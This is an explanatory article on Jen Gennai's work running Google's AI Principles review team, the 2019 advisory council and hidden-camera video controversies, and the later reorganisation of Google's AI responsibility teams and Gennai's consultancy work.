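# Jen Gennai, Google's AI Principles reviews and industry AI governance

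## Gennai's role at Google and how the AI Principles reviews worked

Jen Gennai founded Google's Responsible Innovation team in 2018 and directed it until January 2024. She has since advised companies on AI governance. The team, known internally as RESIN, assessed research papers, products and customer deals against the AI Principles, the rules for artificial intelligence that Gennai helped write and Google published in June 2018. The team's work drew public attention in 2019, through a short-lived external advisory council and a hidden-camera video.

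Gennai came to AI governance from user research. She told the software company HubSpot in an interview that she had spent many years in Trust and Safety, the Google division that fights abuse of its services. She led its user research team and another called User Advocacy. According to Google's speaker biography, *Jen Gennai*, she also founded a team that tested products for fairness, Google's word for reducing bias in how a product treats different groups of people. Stanford Law School's biography, *Head of Responsible Innovation, Google*, dates her work on algorithmic fairness to 2014. Her review team was separate from Google's Ethical AI research group, which Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led until their disputed departures in the winter of 2020–21. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* covers those departures.

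### The AI Principles of 2018

According to both biographies, Gennai co-authored the AI Principles in 2017. Press accounts start a year later, with Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google supplied AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it in April 2018. That month Fortune (2018), citing a Defense One article, reported that Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had told staff at a town hall that the company was drafting ethical principles. She said she was sorry that Google had signed the Maven contract without them. When the Principles came out on 7 June, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) described them as following months of internal debate over Maven.

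The two versions are compatible, since a draft begun before the protest and finished during it would fit every account. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* dates the start of work on an "ethical charter" to 2017 and its publication to 2018, and Greene's remarks describe a text still in progress in April 2018. The biographies are misleading only if they are read to mean that the document was complete in 2017. The dates don't show how much of the final wording, especially the clause on weapons, predates the petition.

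Google set out seven objectives. AI should:

1. be socially beneficial
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias
3. be built and tested for safety
4. be accountable to people
5. incorporate privacy design principles
6. uphold high standards of scientific excellence
7. be made available for uses that accord with these principles

Google then listed four kinds of application it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm; weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people; surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights. It said it would continue working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

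Most of these rules had to be interpreted for each product, and that became the job of Gennai's team. The ban on overall harm lets Google proceed despite a material risk if it believes that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. The weapons clause depends on what counts as a principal purpose. The surveillance clause depends on norms that countries often disagree about, as Google conceded four years later.

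### How a review worked

By December 2018 Google had three groups in place. The Responsible Innovation team handled daily operations and first assessments, senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on particular technologies, and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Google also planned an outside advisory group, which it announced and abandoned in the spring of 2019. The Responsible Innovation team began with about half a dozen full-time employees and had about 30 people by January 2024. Gennai described its members to HubSpot as user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers, policy and privacy advisers and former diplomats, some part-time.

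Google Cloud, the health division and later consumer hardware set up their own committees. The executive group was named the Advanced Technology Review Council, and its membership rotated among leaders from product, research and business.

A one-page summary, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, divides a review into four steps: intake, analysis, decision and adjustment.

Any employee could ask for an AI Principles review of a product, a paper, a partnership or an idea. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), reviewers also searched the pipeline of research and customer deals for projects with heightened risk. They then identified the principles relevant to each case.

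**Analysis.** Reviewers estimated the scale of likely benefits and harms, consulted internal specialists in privacy, security and machine-learning fairness, and searched a library of earlier cases for precedents. Google compared this to case law. In Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), the measure of risk is a product:

risk = magnitude of the harm × its likelihood and frequency

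Reviewers used this to gauge "inherent risk", the risk that exists before any safeguard takes effect, and then matched risks to safeguards. The formula is common in risk management, and one known limitation is that it can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching, which gives the product team an argument for release in almost every case. For example, a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease may raise questions of fairness and privacy, but patients lose its benefits if it never launches.

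The central team decided ordinary cases. Cases that could affect several products or raised especially hard questions went to the executive council, which could require large changes or stop a project. The council's rulings could serve as precedents.

In the adjustment stage, reviewers recommended tests and safeguards, sometimes with advice from outside experts, and the product team changed its plans. Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a set of slides for a Japanese ministry, puts this stage before the decision. That order probably matches practice better than the reverse, since Google wrote in 2022 that most projects won approval if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions.

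Google's handling of facial recognition shows how a precedent worked. In 2018 the executive council backed a proposal from Google Cloud not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let customers build facial recognition into their own software. Media companies still wanted to search their archives for famous faces, so Cloud developed a Celebrity Recognition tool as a narrow exception. Google hired BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a nonprofit, to assess the tool's effect on human rights, and BSR warned that customers might use it for surveillance. Google restricted the tool to vetted customers, defined "celebrity" tightly, barred customers from adding faces and let celebrities opt out. Cloud obtained the council's approval before releasing the tool.

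Cloud's own committees had unusual power. On the one that reviewed custom deals, any of the four senior executives could hold up a contract by disagreeing. In 2019, Cloud's reviewers turned down a product for judging creditworthiness because models trained on existing data could treat people differently by race or gender. When a financial company proposed a similar system in September 2020, an ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against it, according to Claims Journal's *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021). Cloud then paused all custom work of this kind. This is one of the clearer cases of a review costing Google business, since the company had expected the market to be worth billions of dollars a year.

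### A worked case: text-to-speech

The best-documented review began with an academic paper about a text-to-speech system that Google researchers had built. They could train it once on a large body of recordings and then adapt it to a new speaker with far less time and data. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) records the reviewers' reasoning.

Reviewers considered whether publishing the paper might cause overall harm or unfair bias. They saw a benefit for people who had lost their voices to throat surgery or to ALS, a degenerative nerve disease. They weighed this against the risk that someone could fake a particular person's voice to deceive others or get past voice-activated security. They also asked whether the system reproduced some ages, accents or genders more easily than others.

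They concluded that the scope for misuse was limited because the system needed better recordings than a person could simply collect from the internet, and because listeners could still tell the generated voice from the real one. The researchers could publish, with cautionary language according to the 2020 slides, but Google would not release the models or the code for making them from arbitrary recordings.

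Both reasons depended on the technology of the time, so the finding could hold only until voice synthesis improved. More text-to-speech projects came in for review, and Google sent these cases to senior technical and business leaders because many products could use the technology. According to Google's July 2020 account, the leaders weighed better interfaces and accessibility against impersonation, media manipulation and defamation. They recommended approving the technology for Google's products only with user consent and on-device privacy and security measures, and they again refused to open-source the models. These decisions became company-wide policy and shaped Google Cloud's Text-to-Speech service and Google Lens, a visual search tool.

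Reviewers reached similar compromises in other cases. In 2020 they let researchers publish a paper on how attackers can fool detectors of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), but withheld the model the researchers had used. This approach suits a research laboratory, which can publish a paper without releasing the model. It is harder to apply to a consumer product, which is useful only if the public can use it. All these accounts come from Google, which chose the cases.

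### Review counts and withheld releases

Google reported more than 100 reviews in the first six months, up to December 2018. Its reports of 2019 and 2020 each give "hundreds" for the preceding period, as does the report for 2022. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) gives more than 500 for 2023, over twice the year before, which puts the 2022 total at roughly 250 or less. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a post from 2022, refers to "thousands" of reviews since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. That count may have included reviews by Cloud and other divisions, or informal consultations.

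Refusals are harder to count. Google said in 2018 that it had held back "a small number" of uses, and later named some of them. In 2021 it disclosed that reviewers had withheld models that generate photorealistic faces, over concerns about deepfakes. Claims Journal reported that Google had blocked new features for analysing emotions since early 2020, out of concern about cultural insensitivity. Andrew Moore of Google Cloud told Fortune (2022) that Cloud had avoided a customer's plan to measure callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice because of the risk of racial or ethnic bias. In the WIRED article *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, Dave (2024) credited Gennai's team with stopping the release of image generators and voice synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes.

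The reviews delayed Google's release of image generation technology and attached conditions to it. In 2022 Google had two models, Imagen and Parti, that made pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers first had the developers block all images of people, even in internal tests. Staff complained, since rival models allowed them. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that an existing face classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones, so Google relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. Stereotyping remained a problem. In small internal assessments Imagen tended to produce lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, and Google decided not to release it at that time. According to the report for 2023, the company weighed the risk of deepfakes against the value of generated images to small businesses and creators, and agreed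 to make the technology available with testing, filters and other guardrails.

In 2021, the executive council ruled that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that no such model should launch without a full AI Principles review. By the end of 2022, LaMDA, Google's conversational model at the time, had been through eleven reviews.

### Gennai's reasons for the approach

Gennai kept the word "ethics" out of her team's name because, she told HubSpot, people disagree about what is ethical and she did not want to imply that colleagues were behaving unethically. She wanted them to ask who a technology would affect and how it might hurt those people. The name was also practical, because the team depended on engineers coming forward.

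Gennai put harm at the centre of the Principles for a related reason. She said she aimed in the drafting to focus on "the impacts on people and society, not the company or the technology". She singled out historically marginalised groups with little presence in technology companies, because designers are less likely to notice how their products affect people whose lives they don't share. She said years of studying how technology goes wrong for users had prepared her for this.

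Gennai made a business case for early review. At a Google conference in 2022, she said that responsible AI, properly implemented, makes products better by reducing the harm from unfair bias and improving transparency and security. In their 2023 post *Responsible AI*, Gennai and Marian Croak, the head of Google's responsible AI research, went further and wrote that products developed responsibly and ethically "become successful products". They also argued that principles are impossible to apply without a strong governance structure.

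This argument has some merit, since fixing a biased dataset before training costs less than withdrawing a product. But Croak and Gennai cited Google's assessment of its own progress as evidence. The argument also applies only when caution is profitable, so a reviewer could not use it to defend a safeguard that would let a competitor get to market first.

### Voluntary review and the move to the compliance office

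Dave reported that most product teams did not have to seek a review, whereas every project had to pass a privacy review. Leaving the choice to teams was the weakest point in the design. In Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers and Google Cloud's process for customer deals and product releases. Research in areas such as biometrics, identity or children also had to go through a "sensitive topics" review by Gennai's team.

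Google's own account partly differs. The company stated in its report for 2023 that it reviewed all generative AI projects, and the 2021 ruling had already made review a condition for launching a large language model. These statements are consistent if review was compulsory for generative AI and optional for most other products. Even so, a team with a risky project outside the compulsory areas could avoid scrutiny unless reviewers happened to spot it in the pipeline. Incentives also discouraged teams from coming forward. One former employee told Bloomberg that managers discouraged work on fairness as a distraction from "real work", to the point that doing it affected a performance review.

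Compulsory review drew a different complaint, that a procedure meant to catch harm to the public could also flag research that might embarrass the company. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) found that the sensitive topics procedure required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying topics such as face analysis or categories of race and gender. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

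The same worry arose in 2022, when Google moved Gennai's team into the Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google presented the move as a way to centralise governance across its products. According to Dave, some members of the team feared that it would shift their work towards protecting Google and away from preventing harm to consumers. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* later reported an anonymous former employee's claim that the risk assessment had moved from how a model might affect users to what risk it posed to the business. The written framework of 2022 does not explicitly confirm this. It borrows methods from the company's enterprise risk management, but it still defines risk by harm to people and their surroundings. The only evidence of how reviewers applied it is the testimony of unnamed staff.

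The same former employee described how reviews ran day to day as haphazard. Submissions arrived through a Google form, in a system called Case Assessment and Operation Sync, or CHAOS, and staff assigned them to reviewers. There was no deadline unless a team said it was trying to launch, and no alert if the assigned reviewer was away. Many reviewers had no background in AI or technology. Reviewers could ask a product team to test something, but the team could refuse.

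A Google spokesperson replied that the claims were old, reflected "a single former employee's view" and misrepresented how Google launches its AI products. The statement did not address the form, the deadlines or the reviewers' training. The criticism of their training is partly about a deliberate choice, since Google recruited ethicists and human rights specialists and expected them to ask engineers for technical advice. That arrangement works only if the engineers cooperate, so the charge that product teams could refuse a test is more serious. It is also consistent with what Bloomberg and Dave reported about voluntary review.

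## The external advisory council and the hidden-camera video of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), an outside group that it planned to add to its internal reviews. Google ended the council nine days later, before the members had met. That June, Project Veritas, a conservative activist group, published secretly filmed footage of Gennai. Republicans cited the footage as evidence that Google planned to sway the 2020 presidential election.

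### The advisory council

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the council. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), its members would consider difficult questions that arose under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and their advice would complement Google's internal reviews. They would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

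Google chose five academics: Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy at Carnegie Mellon University; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa; De Kai, who works on language processing at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology; Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics specialist at the University of Bath; and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford. The other three members were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, the head of Trumbull, a startup working on automation for energy and defence; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

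The record of Gennai's own part covers only her team's position. 9to5Google (2019) listed the team first among the three internal groups that the council would complement, and a Google speaker biography placed it in Global Affairs, Walker's division. Gennai may well have had some part in the planning, but her team's position isn't evidence that she chose the members or set their agenda.

Most objections were to James. On 1 April a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter asking Google to remove her. CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019) reported that the group pointed to her tweets against the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. James had called the bill "anything but equality" and said it would open women's bathrooms and sports teams to "biological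 males". The employees' main argument, given in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, was that the harms of AI "follow historical patterns of discrimination and exclusion", so people from vulnerable communities should be at the centre of decisions. Gennai had given a similar reason for writing the Principles around harm to people. Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt (2019) in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* that staff had been asking Google to involve marginalised people and that it had done the opposite.

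Acquisti declined his seat on 30 March, writing on Twitter that the council was not "the right forum" for him. Floridi had not known in advance who the other members would be, according to The Register (2019). Gibbens had managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk military drone, according to Google (2019). An Agence France-Presse report in the South China Morning Post noted that her appointment revived concern about military uses of AI. The petition against James had nearly 2,500 signatures by the time Google ended the council on 4 April. Google said that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions.

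A week later, in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) accused the company of giving in to "the mentality of a rage mob". She had taken the invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly, and she regretted that the other members would not be able to question her about her views. She rejected the charge of bigotry, recalling how white pupils had attacked her when she helped to integrate a school in Richmond, Virginia, in 1961. But she did not discuss her tweets about the Equality Act, which the employees had used as evidence.

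### What the council would have done

*What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) gives the fullest account of the council's planned work. At the first meeting, members were going to spend a whole day testing Google's internal draft policy on face recognition. That was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them. Bryson wanted to ask whether the policy also covered learning about people in other ways, such as from their posture, the sound of their speech and laughter, or how they move a pen on a tablet.

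Google told Bryson that it had looked for people from a broad range of backgrounds, with expertise it lacked, who would criticise bluntly but also listen and change their minds. She thought it had found them. She believed everyone would be less safe without the council, including the disadvantaged communities on whose behalf critics had attacked it.

This claim depends on Google acting on the advice. Bryson herself stressed that the council was not an ethics board and that Google never meant it to have executive control. Google had also held back its general-purpose face recognition service in 2018 without an outside council. A day of informed criticism might still have improved the draft, particularly if it covered only faces, but the members could not have required Google to make any changes.

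Several of the experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* considered this lack of authority a basic fault. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights organisation, said such a group needed the power to say no to projects. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products. Four meetings could indeed have covered only a small part of the caseload of Google's internal reviewers. Raicu also faulted Google for announcing the members without saying how it had chosen them. If Google had published the criteria it gave Bryson, critics could at least have argued about whether James met them.

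Kelsey Piper of Vox, in a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), suggested that a better board would make specific recommendations in public and that Google would say whether it had followed them, and why. Google had promised only a summary of the discussions. The members could have disputed that summary, so it would still have given outsiders some information about the reviews that did not depend entirely on Google's choice of cases.

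The end of the external council did not change Google's internal system. The council of senior executives, which held the real power, was still in place, as the headline of The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019) indicated.

### The Project Veritas video

In May 2019 Gennai had dinner at a San Francisco restaurant with people who said they worked for "2 Step Tech Solutions" and wanted to discuss mentoring young women of colour in technology. They were from Project Veritas and filmed her without her consent, as iTnews' *Google senior exec claims entrapment by right-wing activists* reported. On 24 June the group released a 25-minute video that combined the footage with leaked documents and an interview with an anonymous "Google insider".

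In remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2019), Gennai said of Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator who wanted to break up Google, "I love her but she's very misguided." She argued that a break-up would make things worse because smaller companies without Google's resources would "be charged with preventing the next Trump situation". She said of the 2016 election that "everybody got screwed over", including the public and the news media, and that Google had been asking "what happened there and how do we prevent it from happening again".

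According to Legal Insurrection's *Google Employee Discusses Google’s Plan to Prevent “Trump situation” in 2020* (2019), Gennai said Google was also "training our algorithms" and asked whether the outcome would be different if 2016 happened again. Project Veritas concluded that its report "appears to show Google's plans to affect the outcome of the 2020 elections".

Gennai also said that Google had launched the AI Principles because others "were not saying what's fair and what's equitable", and a big company could do so. The Western Journal's *Google Censors Video Evidence of Employee Discussing Work* quotes her as adding that people who voted for the president at the time "do not agree with our definition of fairness".

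Gennai replied on Medium the same day. "Project Veritas got me. Well done," she wrote, according to the Washington Examiner (2019), and admitted that she had "used some imprecise language" in a casual chat. She called the idea that she was a powerful executive confirming a plan to influence the election "absolute, unadulterated nonsense". According to Big If True's *Project Veritas posts questionable document following its Google bias allegations*, she said she had been explaining how her former team, Trust and Safety, was working to prevent the kind of foreign interference seen online in 2016. She added that she was not involved in any of the products in question.

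Gennai accused Project Veritas of having "selectively edited and spliced the video", according to The Daily Beast's *Googler Caught in James O'Keefe Sting*. The group has denied such accusations about its undercover videos in general. YouTube removed the video after a privacy complaint, and Gennai said she received many threatening calls and messages.

### What the recording supports

Some of the recorded words fit Gennai's explanation well. Foreign interference arguably wronged the public and the news media, and "charged with preventing" suggests a duty others expect technology companies to perform. Her argument about resources also fits it, since a small company would struggle to detect an organised foreign campaign.

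The remark about algorithms is harder to explain. "The outcome" more naturally means the result of the election, though it could mean the result of an interference campaign. "Trump situation" also refers to the winning candidate, not the interference. According to Big If True, Project Veritas acknowledged that it was unclear what Gennai meant by preventing 2016 from happening again. The full conversation might settle the question by showing what she had been asked and what the editors cut.

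The recording is reasonable evidence that Gennai was unhappy about what happened in 2016 and thought Google was responsible for preventing at least part of it from happening again. It does not show that anyone at Google changed search results to help a candidate. Gennai was also not an obvious source for information about any such effort, because she ran a small team that reviewed AI projects and had left the division that worked on election interference.

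Her denial of involvement is less convincing if she meant it to cover fairness, because she had helped write the AI Principles, including the one on unfair bias, and her team applied them. In her comment about Trump voters, she admitted that the definition of fairness behind this work was politically contested.

Separately, in one of the leaked documents, Google defined algorithmic unfairness as "unjust or prejudicial treatment" related to characteristics such as race, income, sexual orientation or gender. A company can apply that definition without favouring a political party, for example by checking whether speech software recognises women's speech as accurately as men's. The insider claimed that "fairness" was a cover for manipulating search results to suit a political agenda, but according to Big If True he gave no evidence of censorship or bias against conservatives.

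The definition still involves a choice about which characteristics count. Its examples do not include political opinion, although "such as" leaves room for others. James and the employees who opposed her had disagreed about that choice in April. The employees thought her appointment undermined Google's position on fairness, while James thought fairness required Google to hear conservatives. A reviewer cannot settle that disagreement by measuring how well a product works for different groups.

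### Congress and the Federal Election Commission

On 25 June Senator Ted Cruz raised the video at a Senate hearing with Maggie Stanphill, a Google user experience director. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Stoke Fears About Google’s Neutrality and Influence* (2019) reported that Cruz treated Gennai's phrase "the next Trump situation" as a reference to Trump's election. He also asked whether it was Google's job to stop anyone like Trump from coming to power again, and Stanphill said it was not. According to PJ Media (2019), the wording of that question came from the anonymous insider rather than from Gennai. Another witness, Rashida Richardson of New York University's AI Now Institute, cited research that had found no partisan disparities in search results.

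The next day President Trump said that technology companies were "trying to rig the election" and should be sued, citing "that executive yesterday from Google". At a House hearing, Republicans questioned Google about an internal email, also leaked to Project Veritas, that described the conservative commentators Ben Shapiro and Jordan Peterson and the media group PragerU as Nazis. The email came from another employee, so it is not evidence of what Gennai meant. The Washington Times covered both Trump's remarks and the hearing.

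In January 2021 the Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, received a complaint that Google had made an illegal contribution to Joe Biden's campaign by altering its algorithms to favour him. The complaint cited the video as evidence of Google's motive. In March 2022 the Commission found no reason to believe that Google had broken the law, and closed the case. Its *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022) states that the meaning of "Trump situation" was unclear and that the remark was "insufficient evidence of a company-wide mission to influence the election".

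A company's action counts as a contribution only if its purpose is to influence a federal election, and genuine commercial activity does not count even when a candidate benefits. The Commission based its decision on the complaint and the replies from Google and the Biden campaign. It rejected the claim that Google had made an illegal contribution, but did not establish that Google's search results were neutral.

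Cruz raised the advisory council again on 16 July 2019, at a hearing he chaired (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Google and Censorship through Search Engines*, 2019). He asked Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, why the company had dissolved the council after inviting James (del Guidice, *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded Panel*, 2019). Senator Josh Hawley asked for an independent audit of Google's content moderation, according to his office's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). Bhatia would not commit to one, and told senators he was not sure that a single audit of all Google's guidelines and policies "would be viable", The Washington Times reported.

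Richardson's proposals at the June hearing were more relevant to the AI Principles reviews than an audit of content moderation, which would have revealed little about them. In her testimony, published in *Senate Hearing 116-572*, she said that companies used trade secrecy to block scrutiny, so neither the government nor consumers could properly check their claims. She asked Congress to make companies assess the effects of their algorithms and publish the results before releasing a product. Gennai's team was already making such assessments, but Google decided which of them the public could see.

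## The break-up of the review team and Gennai's advice to industry since 2024

In January 2024 Gennai left her post as head of the Responsible Innovation team, and Google split the team in two. About 90% of its roughly 30 members moved to Trust and Safety, where she had worked before 2018. The others, perhaps three people, stayed in the compliance office. Staff who spoke anonymously for WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* called her departure sudden. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead ethics specialist for the AI Principles, left the same month for Salesforce. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the restructuring.

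Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said the move brought the team "to the center of our well-established trust and safety efforts" and would help Google expand its work. He declined to say how Google would handle AI Principles reviews from then on, and some of the staff did not know. The restructuring added to employees' existing worries that competition with ChatGPT and TikTok would make product development too hasty.

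Gabriel's reason has some merit. He said Trust and Safety's work was already part of product reviews and plans, whereas most product teams could choose whether to consult Gennai's team. But Trust and Safety mainly deals with people who abuse a product, so it could easily give less attention to some of the harms her reviewers looked for, such as stereotyped images, which occur even when everyone uses the product as intended.

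The team had lost responsibility for reviewing Google's most advanced models before the break-up. In 2023 Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The new laboratory's own Responsibility and Safety Council handled ethical reviews of Gemini, its main family of models, according to a technical paper from December 2023.

### Google's review structure after the break-up

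In his April 2024 memo *Building for our AI future*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was investing more in testing. Pichai said these changes would clarify who was accountable for what, and that Google was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features. The standard requirements may have mattered more than the moves, because a requirement that applies to every launch would close the gap that voluntary review had left. Google presented the whole reorganisation as a way to work faster.

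By 2026 Google had separate procedures for models and for the applications built on them. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. Applications go through central risk reviews by experts and, in some cases, a forum for that type of application. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. It makes recommendations, whereas the Advanced Technology Review Council of Gennai's time could stop a project. The Responsibility and Safety Council still has a role in robotics, according to Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*.

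Google also said in the February report that experts review its AI launches. If that covers every launch, the rule is stricter than the one Gennai worked under. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), a post about the report, describes responsible development as "fully embedded" in Google's product and research work. Laurie Richardson runs Trust and Safety, and Helen King runs responsibility at Google DeepMind, so this is the reviewers' own assessment.

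For its most capable models, Google now relies heavily on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when, without safeguards, it could cause severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Google published a report on how it had measured Gemini 3 against these thresholds and why it considered the model safe to release. It gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and commissioned assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. In 2025, an internal Google team also ran more than 350 exercises in which specialists tried to make the company's systems produce harmful content.

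The public therefore knows more about the safety case for Gemini 3 than about most of the hundreds of reviews Gennai's team did each year. However, the thresholds cover only severe harms. Her reviewers asked whether text-to-speech reproduced some accents better than others, and that kind of problem would fall far below any threshold. It would be left to the application reviews and Google's content policies.

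### The AI Principles of 2025 and the Pentagon deal

In February 2025 Google replaced the AI Principles with a new text under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including the exclusions for weapons and surveillance. It still committed to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to human oversight in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

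This weakened the reviewers' position. The old exclusions left plenty of room for interpretation, but a reviewer who concluded that a product was a weapon did not have to show that its harms outweighed its benefits. Under the new text, nearly every decision depends on that comparison.

The change became more important in April 2026, when Google signed a deal that lets the US military use its AI. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a former researcher there, describes trying to stop the deal from the inside. He accuses powerful people and institutions of breaking their promises on AI ethics under pressure. He also writes that Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, insisted that the AI Principles "haven't changed". That could be true if Hassabis meant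 since the rewrite, but the principles have changed since 2018.

The 2018 version allowed some military work, so it might have permitted the deal, depending on what the Pentagon could do with the technology. But reviewers would have had a published clause to apply, and employees could have held the company to it.

### The 2026 plan to move DeepMind's responsibility team

In August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Pichai told staff that the laboratory had to "continue to move fast". Axios reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was then months behind schedule and that several leading researchers had left for competitors.

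Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave the date as early September. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report, members feared for the independence of their research. They also expected to lose access to the work of Gemini's developers, which would make it harder to know what to investigate. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together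 would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

Pichai had given the opposite reason in 2024, when he moved responsibility staff into DeepMind to be near the people building the models. Distance from developers can protect reviewers from pressure to launch, but global affairs has its own interest in how Google looks to governments. Gennai's team, also in global affairs, had depended on engineers' cooperation, so the DeepMind staff's worry about access is reasonable.

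### Gennai's move to consultancy

Gennai initially stayed at Google. In January 2024 her LinkedIn profile listed her as an adviser there on AI ethics and compliance. That May a Berlin conference, re:publica (2024), still introduced her as the leader of the Responsible Innovation team and said she had been at Google for 16 years. The organisers had probably used an old biography, since the team no longer existed in that form.

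She then joined T3, a consultancy that advises companies on risk, regulation and responsible AI. Her start date is uncertain, but she probably had a connection with the firm by April 2025, when the notes to *The Quest for Responsible AI* (2025), her interview on the podcast Leading Transformational Change, linked to T3's website. Compliance Week's *Boards eager for AI adoption, but governance lags* gives her title as partner and head of responsible AI and AI risk management.

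T3 promotes governance as a way to help business. Its co-founder, Gwendoline Grollier, told Thumm in *Responsible AI in Practice* that risk work "is about enabling smarter yeses". Gennai had made much the same case at Google, but she now sells the advice. When she says that companies lack governance, she is also describing the demand for her firm's services, so the claim needs support from people who don't sell them.

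Gennai's profile on Sessionize, a website for conference speakers, credits her with having "shaped" the EU AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO 42001. The EU AI Act is a law whose requirements depend on how risky a system is. The NIST framework is a voluntary guide to finding and managing AI risks. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and auditors can certify companies against it.

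Sessionize does not vouch for what speakers submit, and the profile gives no example of a provision she influenced. Some involvement is plausible, because her re:publica biography says her team was responsible for preparing Google for AI regulation around the world, and Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI* says the company contributed to several government consultations. But many other companies and experts also commented on these frameworks, and submitting comments does not mean that Google or Gennai shaped the result.

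### Boards and governance

After leaving Google, Gennai spoke at a Compliance Week conference on using AI in ethics and compliance work, where she described a "massive" surge in company boards' interest in adopting AI. "There is a lot of movement but a lack of AI governance," she said. She still thought companies should push through the difficulties, because the rewards could be significant.

Independent evidence mostly supports her. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that work on responsible AI is growing but "is not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". It also finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, so "lack" is a little strong if Gennai meant that companies were doing nothing. But counting policies probably makes governance look better than it is. Google had both policies and reviewers,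 and most of its product teams could still avoid a review.

Stanford HAI also points out that it is often unclear whether the developer or the buyer of an AI system should answer for the harm it does. This problem is more relevant to T3's clients than to Google. At Google, Gennai's reviewers could ask a model's engineers to change it, or recommend against releasing it. A bank or retailer that buys a model usually can't do either. It can test the model on its own cases, restrict what employees use it for, negotiate the contract or choose another supplier. Gennai's experience of identifying harms should be useful to such companies, but much of the review procedure she built would not be.

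### Regulation

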